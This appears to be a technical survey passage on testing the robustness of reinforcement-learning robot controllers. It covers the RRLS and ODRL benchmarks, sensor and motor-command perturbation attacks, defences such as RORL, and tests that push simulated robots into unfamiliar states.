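ODRL, a 2024 off-dynamics benchmark by Lyu, Xu and colleagues, tests transfer from a source robot to a target robot with different physics. The differences include friction, gravity, joint limits and body shape. Either robot can be a live simulator or a fixed dataset, which gives four combinations. The learner gets some experience of the target robot, so ODRL measures how well a method adapts, not how well a policy would cope without that experience.

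### How RRLS runs and scores its test

RRLS provides sets with one, two or three varying parameters. For Hopper, the one-parameter set varies friction, nominally 1.0, from 0.1 to 3.0. The two-parameter set adds the torso's mass, from 0.1 to 3.0, and the three-parameter set adds the thigh's mass, from 0.1 to 4.0. Zouitine and colleagues' main comparison used the three-parameter sets on five robots. HumanoidStandup is a human-like figure that starts on the ground and has to stand up. Nominal values are in brackets.

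| Robot | First parameter | Second parameter | Third parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Friction 0.1–3.0 (1.0) | Torso mass 0.1–3.0 (3.53) | Thigh mass 0.1–4.0 (3.93) |
| Walker2d | Friction 0.1–4.0 (0.7) | Torso mass 0.1–5.0 (3.53) | Thigh mass 0.1–6.0 (3.93) |
| HalfCheetah | Friction 0.1–4.0 (0.4) | Torso mass 0.1–7.0 (6.36) | Back thigh mass 0.1–3.0 (1.53) |
| Ant | Torso mass 0.1–3.0 (0.33) | Front left leg mass 0.01–3.0 (0.04) | Front right leg mass 0.01–3.0 (0.06) |
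| HumanoidStandup | Torso mass 0.1–16.0 (8.32) | Right foot mass 0.1–5.0 (1.77) | Left thigh mass 0.1–8.0 (4.53) |

The physics stays fixed within each episode. *Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), a companion paper that reports the same baseline scores, describes a grid with ten divisions per parameter, which makes 1,000 settings, and five episodes in each. Testing one policy can therefore take up to 5 million simulator steps, as many as training it took.

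The average score is the mean over the whole grid, and the worst-case score comes from the setting with the lowest mean. Taking the lowest of 1,000 noisy means makes the worst-case score too low on average. If a policy's true return were 1,000 in every setting, and the five-episode means varied with a standard deviation of 50, the lowest mean would be about 840. Rerunning the worst few settings with fresh episodes removes most of this bias.

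RRLS rescales each method's score $v$ as

$$\frac{v - v_{\text{TD3}}}{\lvert v_{\text{M2TD3}} - v_{\text{TD3}}\rvert},$$

where the TD3 policy trained only in the nominal environment. TD3 always gets 0, and M2TD3 gets 1 wherever it beats TD3. The table gives the mean over the five robots. NR-MDP, the last method in it, trains against an adversary that interferes with the robot's motor commands.

| Method | Average over the grid | Worst case |
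|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0.00 ± 0.68 | 0.00 ± 0.60 |
| Domain randomisation | 1.68 ± 0.72 | 0.52 ± 1.16 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 ± 0.59 | 1.00 ± 1.01 |
| RARL | −0.30 ± 0.71 | 0.33 ± 0.73 |
| NR-MDP | −0.58 ± 0.15 | −0.58 ± 0.45 |

Domain randomisation, which drew new parameters uniformly at the start of each training episode, had the best average, and M2TD3 had the best worst case, as expected from what each method optimises. Domain randomisation also trained on the tested range, while TD3 trained only on unaltered physics. The average and worst-case columns have different units, so the table doesn't show that domain randomisation did three times better on average than in its worst case.

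### What the RRLS scores conceal

The unscaled worst-case returns give a less tidy picture. The figures after ± are standard deviations over ten training runs.

| Robot | TD3 | Domain randomisation | M2TD3 | RARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −124 ± 824 | 20 ± 395 | 2,323 ± 649 | 960 ± 744 |
| HalfCheetah | −546 ± 159 | 2,211 ± 916 | 2,032 ± 410 | −212 ± 219 |
| Hopper | 69 ± 43 | 245 ± 167 | 274 ± 132 | 170 ± 46 |
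| Walker2d | 114 ± 211 | 1,318 ± 778 | 2,214 ± 1,330 | 360 ± 186 |
| HumanoidStandup | 64,577 ± 16,607 | 64,887 ± 30,049 | 71,901 ± 24,317 | 67,822 ± 21,555 |

M2TD3's worst-case lead over domain randomisation is clear only on Ant. On Walker2d the gap is suggestive, at a little under two standard errors, and on Hopper, HalfCheetah and HumanoidStandup it is well within the variation between training runs. HumanoidStandup still contributes 40% of the overall difference between 1.0 and 0.52. The scores are normalised by dividing by the difference between M2TD3 and TD3, which is so small on that robot that the division magnifies the noise. This also causes most of the wide spread in the worst-case column. Domain randomisation's better average is more strongly supported, because it holds clearly on Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper.

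Zouitine and colleagues suggest that HalfCheetah is naturally well balanced, even when its mass or friction changes, so training against the worst case helps little. That would explain why domain randomisation performed about as well as M2TD3 on this robot.

The Hopper row is especially easy to misread because M2TD3's scaled score of 1.0 stands for a return of 274, far below the roughly 1,000 it would get for standing still. Every method's Hopper usually fell early in its worst setting, so the row only compares falling very early with falling slightly later.

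RARL had a higher worst-case return than TD3 on all five robots but a lower average on three of them. On Hopper, for example, RARL's return averaged 276 over the grid, not far above its worst case of 170, while TD3's averaged 733. RARL's policy had no especially bad setting because it did poorly in nearly all of them. A worst-case score should always appear next to the average and nominal scores, because otherwise a uniformly weak policy can look robust.

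### When the physics changes during the episode

An adversary that changes the physics at every step can, for example, make the floor slippery only when Hopper lands. No fixed setting can do this, so such an adversary is too pessimistic a test for a robot with a constant load.

Zouitine and colleagues, in the time-constrained paper, put a limit on how fast the adversary can move. If $\psi_t$ is the vector of physical parameters at step $t$, then

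$$\lVert \psi_{t+1} - \psi_t \rVert \le L.$$

Their example is a pendulum whose rod slowly wears, losing mass or stretching. In the main test, they rescaled each parameter to between 0 and 1 and set $L$ to 0.001. For each finished policy, they trained a separate adversary for 5 million steps, then averaged the return over ten episodes. They checked that the adversaries had stopped improving, because a half-trained adversary would have inflated the scores.

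The next table compares this test with the fixed-physics grid, using the same scaling. TC-M2TD3 is M2TD3 trained against the speed-limited adversary, and its informed version also observes the current physical parameters.

| Method | Fixed physics, average | Fixed physics, worst case | Slow adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 1.68 | 0.52 | 1.47 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| RARL | −0.30 | 0.33 | −0.08 |
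| TC-M2TD3 | 2.91 | 1.02 | 2.90 |
| TC-M2TD3, informed | 3.12 | 0.39 | 3.07 |

Domain randomisation scores lower than M2TD3 in the worst fixed setting but higher against the slow adversary. The informed version of TC-M2TD3 scores highest against the slow adversary, yet its worst-case score under fixed physics is lower than domain randomisation's. Across all five methods, the scores against the slow adversary resemble the average scores much more than the worst-case scores.

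The speed limit probably explains this. An adversary that started in the middle of the three-parameter range would need at least 866 steps to reach a corner, and an episode lasts at most 1,000. If the worst physics lies in a corner, the robot spends most of the episode under milder physics. "Worst case" in this test therefore means the worst path the adversary could take at that speed, and the result depends on $L$ and the starting point as much as on the range. Zouitine and colleagues also ran a test in which the parameters started at a random point and drifted at random, with $L$ a hundred times larger, at 0.1. The policies trained against the slow adversary outperformed the others in that test too.

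A policy's score against its own training adversary is much harder to interpret. Zouitine and colleagues ran this test on Hopper in RRLS, where NR-MDP scored 3,140 and RARL scored 1,040. On the fixed grid, NR-MDP averaged only 340. Its adversary disturbed motor commands around the nominal physics, so a high score against it showed little about how the policy would control a robot with different masses. RRLS warns against comparing the two methods by this measure because their adversaries had different powers.

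IWOCS (incremental worst-case search), from the group behind RRLS, uses fixed physics instead of a step-by-step adversary. It searches for the physics setting in which the current policy does worst, adds it to a list, trains a policy for the settings on the list and repeats. This matches the case of a constant, unknown load, and the list is a useful record of where the policy was weak.

### DROCO and the testing of offline policies

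The RRLS methods all learned online in the simulator. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (Qiao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested policies that had learned from fixed datasets, which combined recordings from the robot of interest with recordings from a robot with different physics.

Qiao and colleagues first tested an existing method, IGDF, on Hopper. They trained a policy on the full D4RL expert dataset plus a million samples from a Hopper with restricted joint rotation. They then ran it on the normal Hopper and on versions with easy, medium and hard kinematic changes, using levels that Lyu and colleagues had defined. The policy lost 40.9% of its performance at the medium level and 72.4% at the hard level. With only a tenth of the D4RL data, the losses were larger at every level.

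Qiao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because the policy fits the dynamics in its dataset, and a smaller dataset reflects the true dynamics less closely. A tenth of the data also covers the robot's states less densely, so unfamiliar states may have contributed. The four-cell design would help separate the two explanations.

Qiao and colleagues' own method, DROCO, uses the altered robot's recordings pessimistically, in that several learned models predict where an action would have led on the normal robot and training uses the prediction with the lowest value. They compared it with IGDF and OTDF, another method that filters the altered robot's recordings. Their detailed results are for HalfCheetah, with expert data from a robot with altered kinematics. Besides changing kinematics (joint limits) and morphology (body shape), they used an attack that replaces each next state with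 the nearby state that has the lowest estimated value.

| | DROCO | OTDF | IGDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised score, nominal physics | 67.4 | 79.6 | 47.6 |
| Loss under easy kinematic change | 19.3% | over 50% | over 50% |
| Loss under easy morphological change | 42.1% | 62.4% | 78.9% |
| Loss under the strongest attack | 37.9% | 73.6% | 84.0% |

Percentage losses can favour a method with a low starting score, so it helps to convert them back to scores. Under the easy morphological change, the scores come to about 39 for DROCO, 30 for OTDF and 10 for IGDF. Under the strongest attack, they are about 42, 21 and 8. DROCO was therefore ahead in absolute terms as well, although OTDF was the better choice for an unaltered robot.

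All three methods were trained on recordings from a robot with altered kinematics, but none were trained on recordings from one with altered morphology. Qiao and colleagues attribute DROCO's smaller loss on the kinematic test to this partial familiarity. The attack also resembles DROCO's training, since both search for a low-valued state near the expected one. It is therefore a fair check that the training worked, but weaker evidence about other kinds of disturbance. The attack can also move the robot to a state that no change of mass or friction would produce, and it depends on value estimates that may be wrong.

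### Ranges that mislead

If every policy keeps nearly all of its nominal return, the range is probably too mild to separate them. One remedy is to widen it until the return of a plain baseline, such as TD3 or behavioural cloning, clearly drops, and to choose the final range before running the methods of interest.

Several of the ranges in RRLS are lopsided. Hopper's nominal torso mass is 3.53, but the tested range ends at 3.0, so every Hopper in the two- and three-parameter sets has a lighter torso than normal. A high score on those sets therefore doesn't show that the policy can carry a load. The grid also leaves out the nominal robot, so the tester has to run it separately to calculate retention. HalfCheetah's torso ranges from a sixtieth of its nominal mass to only 10% above it.

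Ant's ranges lean the other way, with a torso up to nine times its nominal mass and a front left leg up to 75 times. If the ten test values run evenly from 0.01 to 3.0, the leg's first two masses are 0.01 and 0.34, against a nominal 0.04. The grid therefore skips moderate changes, going from a quarter of the nominal mass to more than eight times it. HalfCheetah's friction range is similarly skewed, with 92% of it above the nominal value, so the average score mostly reflects performance on unusually grippy floors. Gu and colleagues' gravity range in Robust-Gymnasium never goes below Earth's.

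Averages are especially sensitive to such choices. Suppose a policy earns 3,000 on grippy floors and 500 on slippery ones. Its average is 2,750 if 90% of the settings are grippy, but 1,750 if half are. A policy that earns 2,200 everywhere would rank below it in the first case and above it in the second.

Very severe changes make every method score so low that the test no longer shows differences between them. In *GEM*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) scaled the masses of MuJoCo robots at test time without retraining any policy. GEM is an offline method that proposes many candidate actions and picks one that has a high estimated value and resembles the recorded behaviour. On AntMaze, where the four-legged Ant has to walk to a goal in a maze, every method scored near zero, including behavioural cloning, whereas GEM averages 66 on the same tasks in the standard test.

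Wang and colleagues published the AntMaze results but declined to interpret them as a failure of the algorithms. They blamed the combination of the perturbation and the scoring, which they considered uninformative for a task that gives a reward only at the goal. An Ant that walks most of the way and one that falls over at once both get zero. The results therefore don't show whether the altered Ants were physically unable to reach the goal, too slow to get there in time, or badly controlled, and they don't rule out a fault in the test code.

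Running the perturbation code with a mass multiplier of exactly 1 would help narrow this down. If the score doesn't match the standard test, the fault is in the code or the scoring. If it matches, multipliers closer to 1, such as 0.9 and 1.1, show where performance starts to fall, and the distance covered towards the goal shows whether the robot is walking slowly or collapsing immediately.

### Training specialists to find what is achievable

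To find out whether a better policy could have succeeded, which none of those checks shows, the tester needs to train a specialist policy online in one altered environment and run it only there.

A specialist also changes which setting looks worst. Suppose a Hopper policy gives these results.

| Setting | Tested policy | Specialist | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very slippery floor | 600 | 800 | 200 |
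| Heavy torso | 1,500 | 3,000 | 1,500 |

The policy's lowest return is 600, on the slippery floor, but that is already close to the best known result there. A better policy could improve the return most with the heavy torso. The ordinary worst-case score would stay at 600 even if a new method doubled the return with the heavy torso. If one setting in a grid of 1,000 makes every possible policy fall immediately, that setting determines every policy's worst-case score, regardless of the results in the other 999.

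Subtracting the two returns is safer than dividing them. HalfCheetah's returns can be negative, and Hopper's can be so small that a few extra steps before a fall change the ratio a lot.

Training 1,000 specialists to cover a whole RRLS grid would take 5 billion steps, at 5 million steps each. Training them only at the eight corners of a three-parameter range would take 40 million steps, and the tester can then add specialists for the settings where every policy did badly. Neighbouring settings usually have similar limits, so a few specialists can cover much of the grid.

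A specialist's failure is weaker evidence than its success, because training can fail for reasons unrelated to the robot's body. An Ant with one very heavy leg might be able to walk in a way the algorithm never finds. Training several times, training for longer and starting from the nominal policy make a missed solution less likely. If the tested policy outperforms the specialist, the specialist hasn't learned enough.

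The specialist also has an advantage over the tested policy because it only has to control one body. For tested policies without memory, a single memoryless policy trained across all the specialists' settings therefore gives a second, lower reference point.

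## Disturbing sensors and motor commands

To test for signal faults, the tester adds an error to the readings that enter the policy or to the commands that leave it.

### Errors in the observations

At each step, the tester gives the policy an altered copy $\tilde s$ of the true state $s$. The policy picks its action from $\tilde s$, but the robot moves and earns its reward from $s$:

$$a \sim \pi(\cdot\mid\tilde s), \qquad s' \sim P_0(\cdot\mid s,a), \qquad \lvert\tilde s_i - s_i\rvert \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every sensor } i.$$

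The simplest test draws each error at random between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. These errors partly cancel from one step to the next, and large errors on all sensors at once are rare. Hopper has 11 observations, so the chance that every error is at least $\varepsilon/2$ in size is 1 in 2,048. For HalfCheetah, which has 17, the chance is 1 in 131,072. A policy can therefore do well under random noise and still fail under a particular error of the same size.

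An adversarial test searches for such an error. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *RORL*, used two criteria. "Action diff" selects the reading that most changes the policy's distribution over actions. "Min Q" selects the reading that leads to the action with the lowest estimated value in the true state:

$$\min_{\tilde s}\ Q(s, \pi(\tilde s)).$$

A large change in torque while Hopper's foot is in the air may matter less than a small one at landing. The Min Q attack can account for this, but only if its value estimates are accurate.

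Other attacks require training. Robust SARSA fits a new value function to the policy under test, while SA-RL and PA-AD train a second policy to choose the errors. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) explains that attacks are learned because methods borrowed from image classification treat each step separately and don't account for later consequences.

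| Attack | Error it selects | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Any error within the bound | No knowledge of the policy |
| Action diff | The one that most changes the action | The policy's action distribution, and preferably its gradients |
| Min Q | The one that leads to the lowest-valued action | The policy and its value function |
| Robust SARSA | The one that leads to the lowest-valued action | The policy, plus runs from which to learn a value function |
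| SA-RL, PA-AD | Errors that lower the return over the whole episode | Many training episodes against the policy |

Action diff has some theoretical support, because a policy whose actions barely change can't lose much return. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, corrected an earlier version of the bound to

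$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^{\text{wc}}) \le \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\ \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D_{TV}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi^{\text{wc}})\right],$$

where $\pi^{\text{wc}}$ is the policy under the worst attack, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in absolute value, and $D_{TV}$ measures the difference between two distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the constant is $20{,}000\,R_{\max}$, but two discounted returns can never differ by more than $200\,R_{\max}$. The bound therefore guarantees nothing unless the average difference is below 0.01. It is a reason to try the attack, but rarely a useful guarantee of safety.

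### Scaling the error to each sensor

An error of 0.1 means 0.1 metres for Hopper's torso height and 0.1 radians per second for a joint's velocity. If the height normally has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres and the velocity 5 radians per second, the same error is a full standard deviation for the height but a fiftieth of one for the velocity. The test then almost entirely measures how the policy handles errors in the height sensor.

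The usual fix is to divide each observation by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$ before applying the bound, so that sensor $i$ can be wrong by up to $\varepsilon\sigma_i$ in its own units. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the largest errors in the example become 1 centimetre and 0.5 radians per second. Yang and colleagues normalised observations this way for all the methods in their main attack comparison.

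Expert and medium recordings of the same robot have different standard deviations $\sigma_i$, so policies normalised by their own datasets face different physical errors at the same $\varepsilon$. A fair comparison uses one set of $\sigma_i$ for every policy. For imitating a particular real sensor, the manufacturer's error figures are a better guide than the spread of the data.

### RORL and conservative Q-learning

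Yang and colleagues first attacked conservative Q-learning (CQL) policies trained on D4RL's Walker2d-medium data. Very small errors in the sensor readings significantly reduced performance, even though CQL lowers its value estimates for actions missing from the training data. The learned value estimates also changed sharply between neighbouring states.

Their remedy, RORL (robust offline reinforcement learning), trains ten value functions and adds three terms to the training objective:

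- Policy smoothing penalises the largest change in the action distribution within a small distance of each recorded state.
- Value smoothing does the same for the value estimates, with four times as much weight on increases as on decreases.
- An uncertainty penalty lowers the estimates at slightly altered states where the ten value functions disagree.

The uncertainty penalty is there because smoothing can spread high values from recorded states to dangerous ones nearby.

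For the attack tests, Yang and colleagues used the medium datasets and raised $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 0.3. They compared RORL with EDAC, an earlier method that also uses several value functions. The table gives the normalised score averaged over all attack strengths. "Sampled" attacks use the worst of 50 random readings, and "gradient" attacks start with 20 random readings and improve each over ten steps.

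| Robot and method | Random | Action diff, sampled | Action diff, gradient | Min Q, sampled | Min Q, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, RORL | 58.6 | 49.5 | 38.0 | 43.5 | 28.2 |
| HalfCheetah, EDAC | 59.2 | 44.5 | 33.0 | 38.1 | 25.0 |
| Walker2d, RORL | 94.1 | 91.0 | 56.9 | 71.0 | 43.3 |
| Walker2d, EDAC | 95.1 | 68.3 | 37.2 | 62.1 | 35.9 |
| Hopper, RORL | 84.8 | 78.4 | 53.9 | 51.5 | 34.7 |
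| Hopper, EDAC | 72.2 | 69.7 | 45.5 | 38.3 | 23.7 |

RORL scored higher than EDAC under every adversarial attack, though by only about three points on HalfCheetah under the strongest one. If the test had used only random noise, EDAC would have scored slightly higher on two of the three robots.

RORL also averaged 85.7 on the standard D4RL test, but Yang and colleagues trained separate policies, with stronger smoothing, for the attack tests. The two results therefore don't show that one policy can achieve both.

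### What RoAd-RL found about defences

RORL changes how the policy learns. Another approach, which needs no retraining, is to clean up the readings a finished policy receives. Mohan, Kriegl and Schön (2026) compared several ways of doing this in *RoAd-RL*. They tested agents on landing a simulated spacecraft (LunarLander) and driving on a simulated motorway (Highway), not on controlling MuJoCo robots. They trained the agents with PPO, SAC or DQN, a value-based method for discrete actions.

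The three attacks follow the gradient of the policy's loss. FGSM takes one step, PGD takes ten smaller ones, and JSMA alters only the most influential features. The score is the average return over attack strengths up to 0.05, divided by the same agent's return without attack or defence, so 1 means no drop in average return.

| Agent, under PGD | No defence | Average of last 3 readings | Rounding to 4 bits | Clipping outliers | Replacing suspicious readings |
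|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, SAC | 0.590 | 0.752 | 0.346 | −0.846 | −0.634 |
| LunarLander, DQN | 0.848 | 0.871 | 0.429 | −0.467 | −2.019 |
| Highway, SAC | 1.004 | 0.530 | 0.979 | 0.302 | 0.170 |

Averaging recent readings helped on LunarLander but roughly halved the score of the SAC driver, which the attack had not harmed. Clipping outliers and replacing suspicious readings did far more damage than the attack in all three rows. A defence therefore also needs to be tested without an attack, in the environment where it will run.

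The attacks in RoAd-RL act before the defence and use gradients of the policy without it. An attacker who took the defence's averaging into account might do more harm, so the improvement from 0.590 to 0.752 probably overstates how much the defence helps.

PPO scored above 1 on LunarLander under all three attacks, with a high of 1.471. Mohan and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness, because the policy was already weak and small errors sometimes improved it by accident.

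### Errors in the motor commands

In a command test, the policy receives correct readings, but the motors execute something other than its output. Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations*, used

$$a' = a + \delta \odot a,$$

where $\delta$ has one entry per motor, between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Each motor therefore delivers $1+\delta_i$ times the requested torque. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, that is between 70% and 130%. The multipliers stay fixed for the whole episode, as they might with a worn motor, and don't represent delays.

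Ayabe and colleagues either drew $\delta$ at random or searched for a harmful value by differential evolution. The search starts with a population of random vectors: 45 for Hopper, 90 for HalfCheetah and 120 for Ant. To make a new candidate, it adds a scaled difference between two members to the most harmful vector so far, then replaces some entries of the result with those of an existing member. The candidate replaces that member if the robot's average return under the candidate is no higher than under the member. The result after 30 generations is the adversarial $\delta$. The tester only needs to run the policy and record its return, and doesn't need access to gradients or a value function.

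The offline methods were BCQ and TD3+BC, which keep the policy close to the recorded actions, and IQL, which learns values without evaluating actions outside the data. The online methods were PPO, SAC and TD3. The perturbation strength was 0.3 for Hopper and HalfCheetah and 0.5 for Ant. Each figure below is the mean return of three methods, with 1,000 episodes per method.

| Robot | Training | No fault | Random fault | Adversarial fault |
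|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Offline, expert data | 2,533 | 1,624 | 376 |
| Hopper | Offline, medium-expert data | 2,289 | 1,359 | 462 |
| Hopper | Offline, medium data | 1,733 | 1,389 | 649 |
| Hopper | Online | 3,039 | 2,036 | 426 |
| HalfCheetah | Offline, expert data | 10,814 | 7,756 | 595 |
| HalfCheetah | Offline, medium-expert data | 9,756 | 7,439 | 1,817 |
| HalfCheetah | Offline, medium data | 5,536 | 5,103 | 3,281 |
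| HalfCheetah | Online | 7,187 | 5,997 | 4,180 |
| Ant | Offline, expert data | 4,467 | 3,090 | −1,280 |
| Ant | Offline, medium-expert data | 4,323 | 3,483 | 1,459 |
| Ant | Offline, medium data | 3,980 | 3,247 | 1,711 |
| Ant | Online | 5,641 | 4,183 | 1,427 |

(The Hopper medium-expert averages come from the three methods' individual results. The paper prints 1,262 and 700 for the two faults, which don't match those results.)

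Ayabe and colleagues conclude that offline policies are more vulnerable than online ones. The difference is very large for expert data on HalfCheetah and Ant. It is negligible on Hopper, because every group's return falls below the return for standing still.

The training data matter at least as much as whether a policy is trained offline or online. HalfCheetah policies trained offline on medium data kept 59% of their return under the adversarial fault, compared with 58% for policies trained online. On Ant, the medium-data policies kept 43% and the online ones 25%.

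Ayabe and colleagues attribute this to coverage, or how widely the recorded states and actions are spread. They grouped the recordings into 100 clusters and found that medium data were spread more evenly across them than expert data for HalfCheetah and Ant, but not for Hopper. Speed may also explain the HalfCheetah result, because the medium-data policies ran about half as fast and a slower gait may tolerate motor errors better. Speed is a less convincing explanation for Ant, where the return without a fault differed by only 11%.

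### Why altered recordings did not help

Training under disturbance often makes online methods more robust, so Ayabe and colleagues tried an offline equivalent. They applied the same kind of multipliers to the actions in the expert data and retrained the policies. With random multipliers, the results changed little on Hopper and Ant and got worse on HalfCheetah. With adversarial multipliers, the average return fell even without a fault, to 454 on Hopper, 857 on HalfCheetah and 1,069 on Ant.

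The altered recordings paired the new actions with the old outcomes. In the one-dimensional example, a robot at $x = 1$ reaches the target with the action $-1/b_0$. Reducing the recorded action by 30% gives a false record in which $-0.7/b_0$ reaches the target. If a policy copies that action on a robot whose motor delivers 70% of each command, the motor produces only $-0.49/b_0$. The correct command for that motor is about $-1.43/b_0$, so training on the altered data makes the effect of the fault worse. Real recordings from a robot with weak motors would contain the true outcomes, but this experiment doesn't show whether training on them would help.

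Training with the fault helps. In *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) took TD3+BC policies trained on expert data and trained them online for another million steps, with adversarial multipliers in some episodes. The table gives normalised scores under adversarial faults.

| Robot | Offline only | Then online, no faults | Then online, adversarial faults |
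|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 13.7 | 16.7 | 83.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 12.1 | 41.0 | 55.3 |
| Ant | −21.0 | 32.9 | 91.6 |

On HalfCheetah, most of the improvement came from online training without faults. On Hopper, nearly all of it came from training with faults, and the score without a fault fell from 111.1 to 84.3.

### When a weak attack makes a policy look robust

An adversarial score is an upper limit on the true worst-case score, because a better search might find a more harmful perturbation. In the RORL experiments on Walker2d, RORL scored 91.0 under the sampled action-diff attack, which alone would suggest that the policy was almost unaffected. Under the gradient version of the attack, with the same criterion and the same bound, it scored 56.9.

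Min Q can also understate a policy's weaknesses, because it normally relies on the policy's own value function, and an uneven one can mislead the search. When Yang and colleagues repeated the attack on Walker2d with the same value functions for both methods, RORL's lead over EDAC at the greatest strength grew from 37.3 to 51.2 points, so the first test had made EDAC look better than it was.

Attacks that involve training have their own settings, and poor settings make them weak. Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 attackers for each method on each robot, compared with 30, 50 or 216 in earlier work. On Walker2d, the return of WocaR-RL, a method designed to resist observation attacks, fell from 6,403 to 185 under attack. Adding a smoothing penalty lowered its undisturbed return to 4,800 but raised its return under attack to 4,444.

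No single kind of attack was always the strongest. RaC-Mono, one of Andam and colleagues' own methods, scored 3,108 on Walker2d under SA-RL but only 1,603 under PA-AD. It makes sense to run several kinds of attack and report each policy's lowest score, because weak attacks would raise an average. The full search took about 1,382 processor-hours per method and robot, which is more computing time than many researchers have.

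Some checks take much less work. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021), a study of image classifiers, lists several signs of a working attack. Attacks with many steps should do more harm than attacks with one, and attacks with access to the model's internals should outperform those without. An attack with no limit on the size of the perturbation should always succeed.

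RoAd-RL's DQN lander fails the first check: it scores 0.793 under one-step FGSM and 0.848 under ten-step PGD. Mohan and colleagues suggest that one step was enough to push the sensor reading across a sensitive boundary. The step size may also have contributed. Each PGD step is a tenth of the permitted error, so PGD reaches the limit only if all ten steps go in the same direction, whereas FGSM reaches it in one step.

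An attack can also be too strong, because no policy can succeed if the errors hide everything it needs to know.

### Smooth but wrong

A HalfCheetah policy that always commands zero torque would lose no return in either kind of test, because sensor errors don't change its output and scaling a zero command still gives zero. The policy also doesn't move the robot forward, but only its undisturbed return would show this.

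A noise test can also fail to reveal that a policy is good in familiar states but useless elsewhere. At $x = 2$ in the one-dimensional example, the cut-off policy still outputs zero when its sensor is wrong by up to 0.2 in either direction, so it is perfectly smooth there but never moves the robot. The full policy's output changes with every sensor error, but it still brings the robot to within 0.2 of the target in one step.

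The results for RORL also show that smoothness isn't enough. On Walker2d, RORL averaged 71.2 over the five attacks, compared with 65.3 without policy smoothing and 45.2 without the uncertainty penalty. When Yang and colleagues added smoothing to EDAC without that penalty, EDAC's overall performance under attack got worse.

The altered states in RORL's training are very close to the data, although Yang and colleagues call them out-of-distribution. In the attack experiments, the uncertainty penalty applied to states within 0.03 standard deviations of a recorded one on every sensor. A hard shove can move a robot several standard deviations away. An attack may eventually drive the robot that far by causing a series of bad actions, but the tester doesn't control where it ends up, and the sensor readings are still wrong when it gets there. If the robot then falls, the cause could be the false readings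 or a policy that would have failed in that state even with accurate ones.

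## Moving the robot into states missing from the data

A displacement test separates those two causes. The tester moves the robot's body into an unusual state without changing the sensors, motors or physics. If the robot falls, either the policy acted badly in that state or no policy could have prevented the fall.

### Four ways to displace a robot

| Displacement | Procedure | Strength | Main measurement |
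|---|---|---|---|
| Push | Partway through an episode, apply a force or replace the policy's actions with random ones, then hand control back | Force and duration, or size and number of random actions | Falls, time to recover |
| State noise | Pause the simulator, alter the true positions and velocities, resume | Standard deviations per coordinate | Falls, time to recover |
| Altered start | Begin the episode in an unusual pose | Tilt, height, joint angles, velocities | Share of starts that lead to a normal gait |
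| Removed region | Delete the recorded transitions in one part of the state space, train on the rest, start the robot there | Size of the region | Steps needed to get out |

The number of steps is a poor measure of a push because step length varies between environments. A force $F$ lasting $t$ seconds changes the speed of a free body of mass $m$ by $Ft/m$. For a 15-kilogram robot, 100 newtons over ten steps comes to about 0.5 metres per second with Hopper's step length and 3.3 with HalfCheetah's. In MuJoCo, an applied force stays on until the script sets it back to zero, so forgetting to reset it turns a brief push into a permanent dynamics shift. Random actions are easier to program, but they can only put the robot in states that its own motors can reach.

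State noise is easy to confuse with sensor noise. State noise actually tilts Hopper, and the policy's observations show that tilt correctly, whereas sensor noise can make the observations show a tilt while Hopper is upright. Random changes to a pose can also put a foot below the floor, and the simulator then throws the robot into the air. The tester should discard those states.

The standard test already varies the robot's starting state, but only slightly. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2022) point out in *State Deviation Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that a D4RL HalfCheetah dataset has about 1,000 starting states, while the simulator varies 17 coordinates at each reset. Splitting each coordinate's range in half gives 131,072 combinations, so the dataset misses more than 99% of them. But each coordinate starts within 0.1 of its usual value, so only the combinations are new,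 and they may need little skill to handle.

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024) deleted the data for one region of a maze, started the agent in that region and counted the steps it took to get back to familiar states. As a control, the tester can train a second policy with the same algorithm on the complete data and start it from the same place. If both policies fail, the missing data are not the reason.

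### How a policy can learn to go back

An offline algorithm can't visit states missing from its data, so ordinary offline training gives the policy no practice in them. Several methods try to provide that practice by adding a little noise to recorded states and teaching the policy to choose actions that lead back to states the data cover well. The perturbed state is $\hat s = s + \beta\epsilon$, where $s$ is the recorded state, $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise and $\beta$ sets the size of the noise.

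State deviation correction (SDC), the method of Zhang and colleagues, learns two models. A dynamics model $M$ predicts where an action leads. A second model, $U$, predicts the next state that the recorded behaviour would reach from $s$. Training then keeps the following quantity small:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\left[\mathrm{MMD}\big(M(\cdot\mid\hat s,\pi(\hat s)),\ U(\cdot\mid s)\big)\right].$$

$D$ is the dataset, and MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) measures how far apart two sets of samples are. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the data include a robot moving from 1 to 0. SDC starts an imaginary robot at 1.2 and trains the policy to bring it to 0 as well, using the action $-1.2/b_0$. SDC adds this training to conservative Q-learning, which still trains the policy to choose high-value actions.

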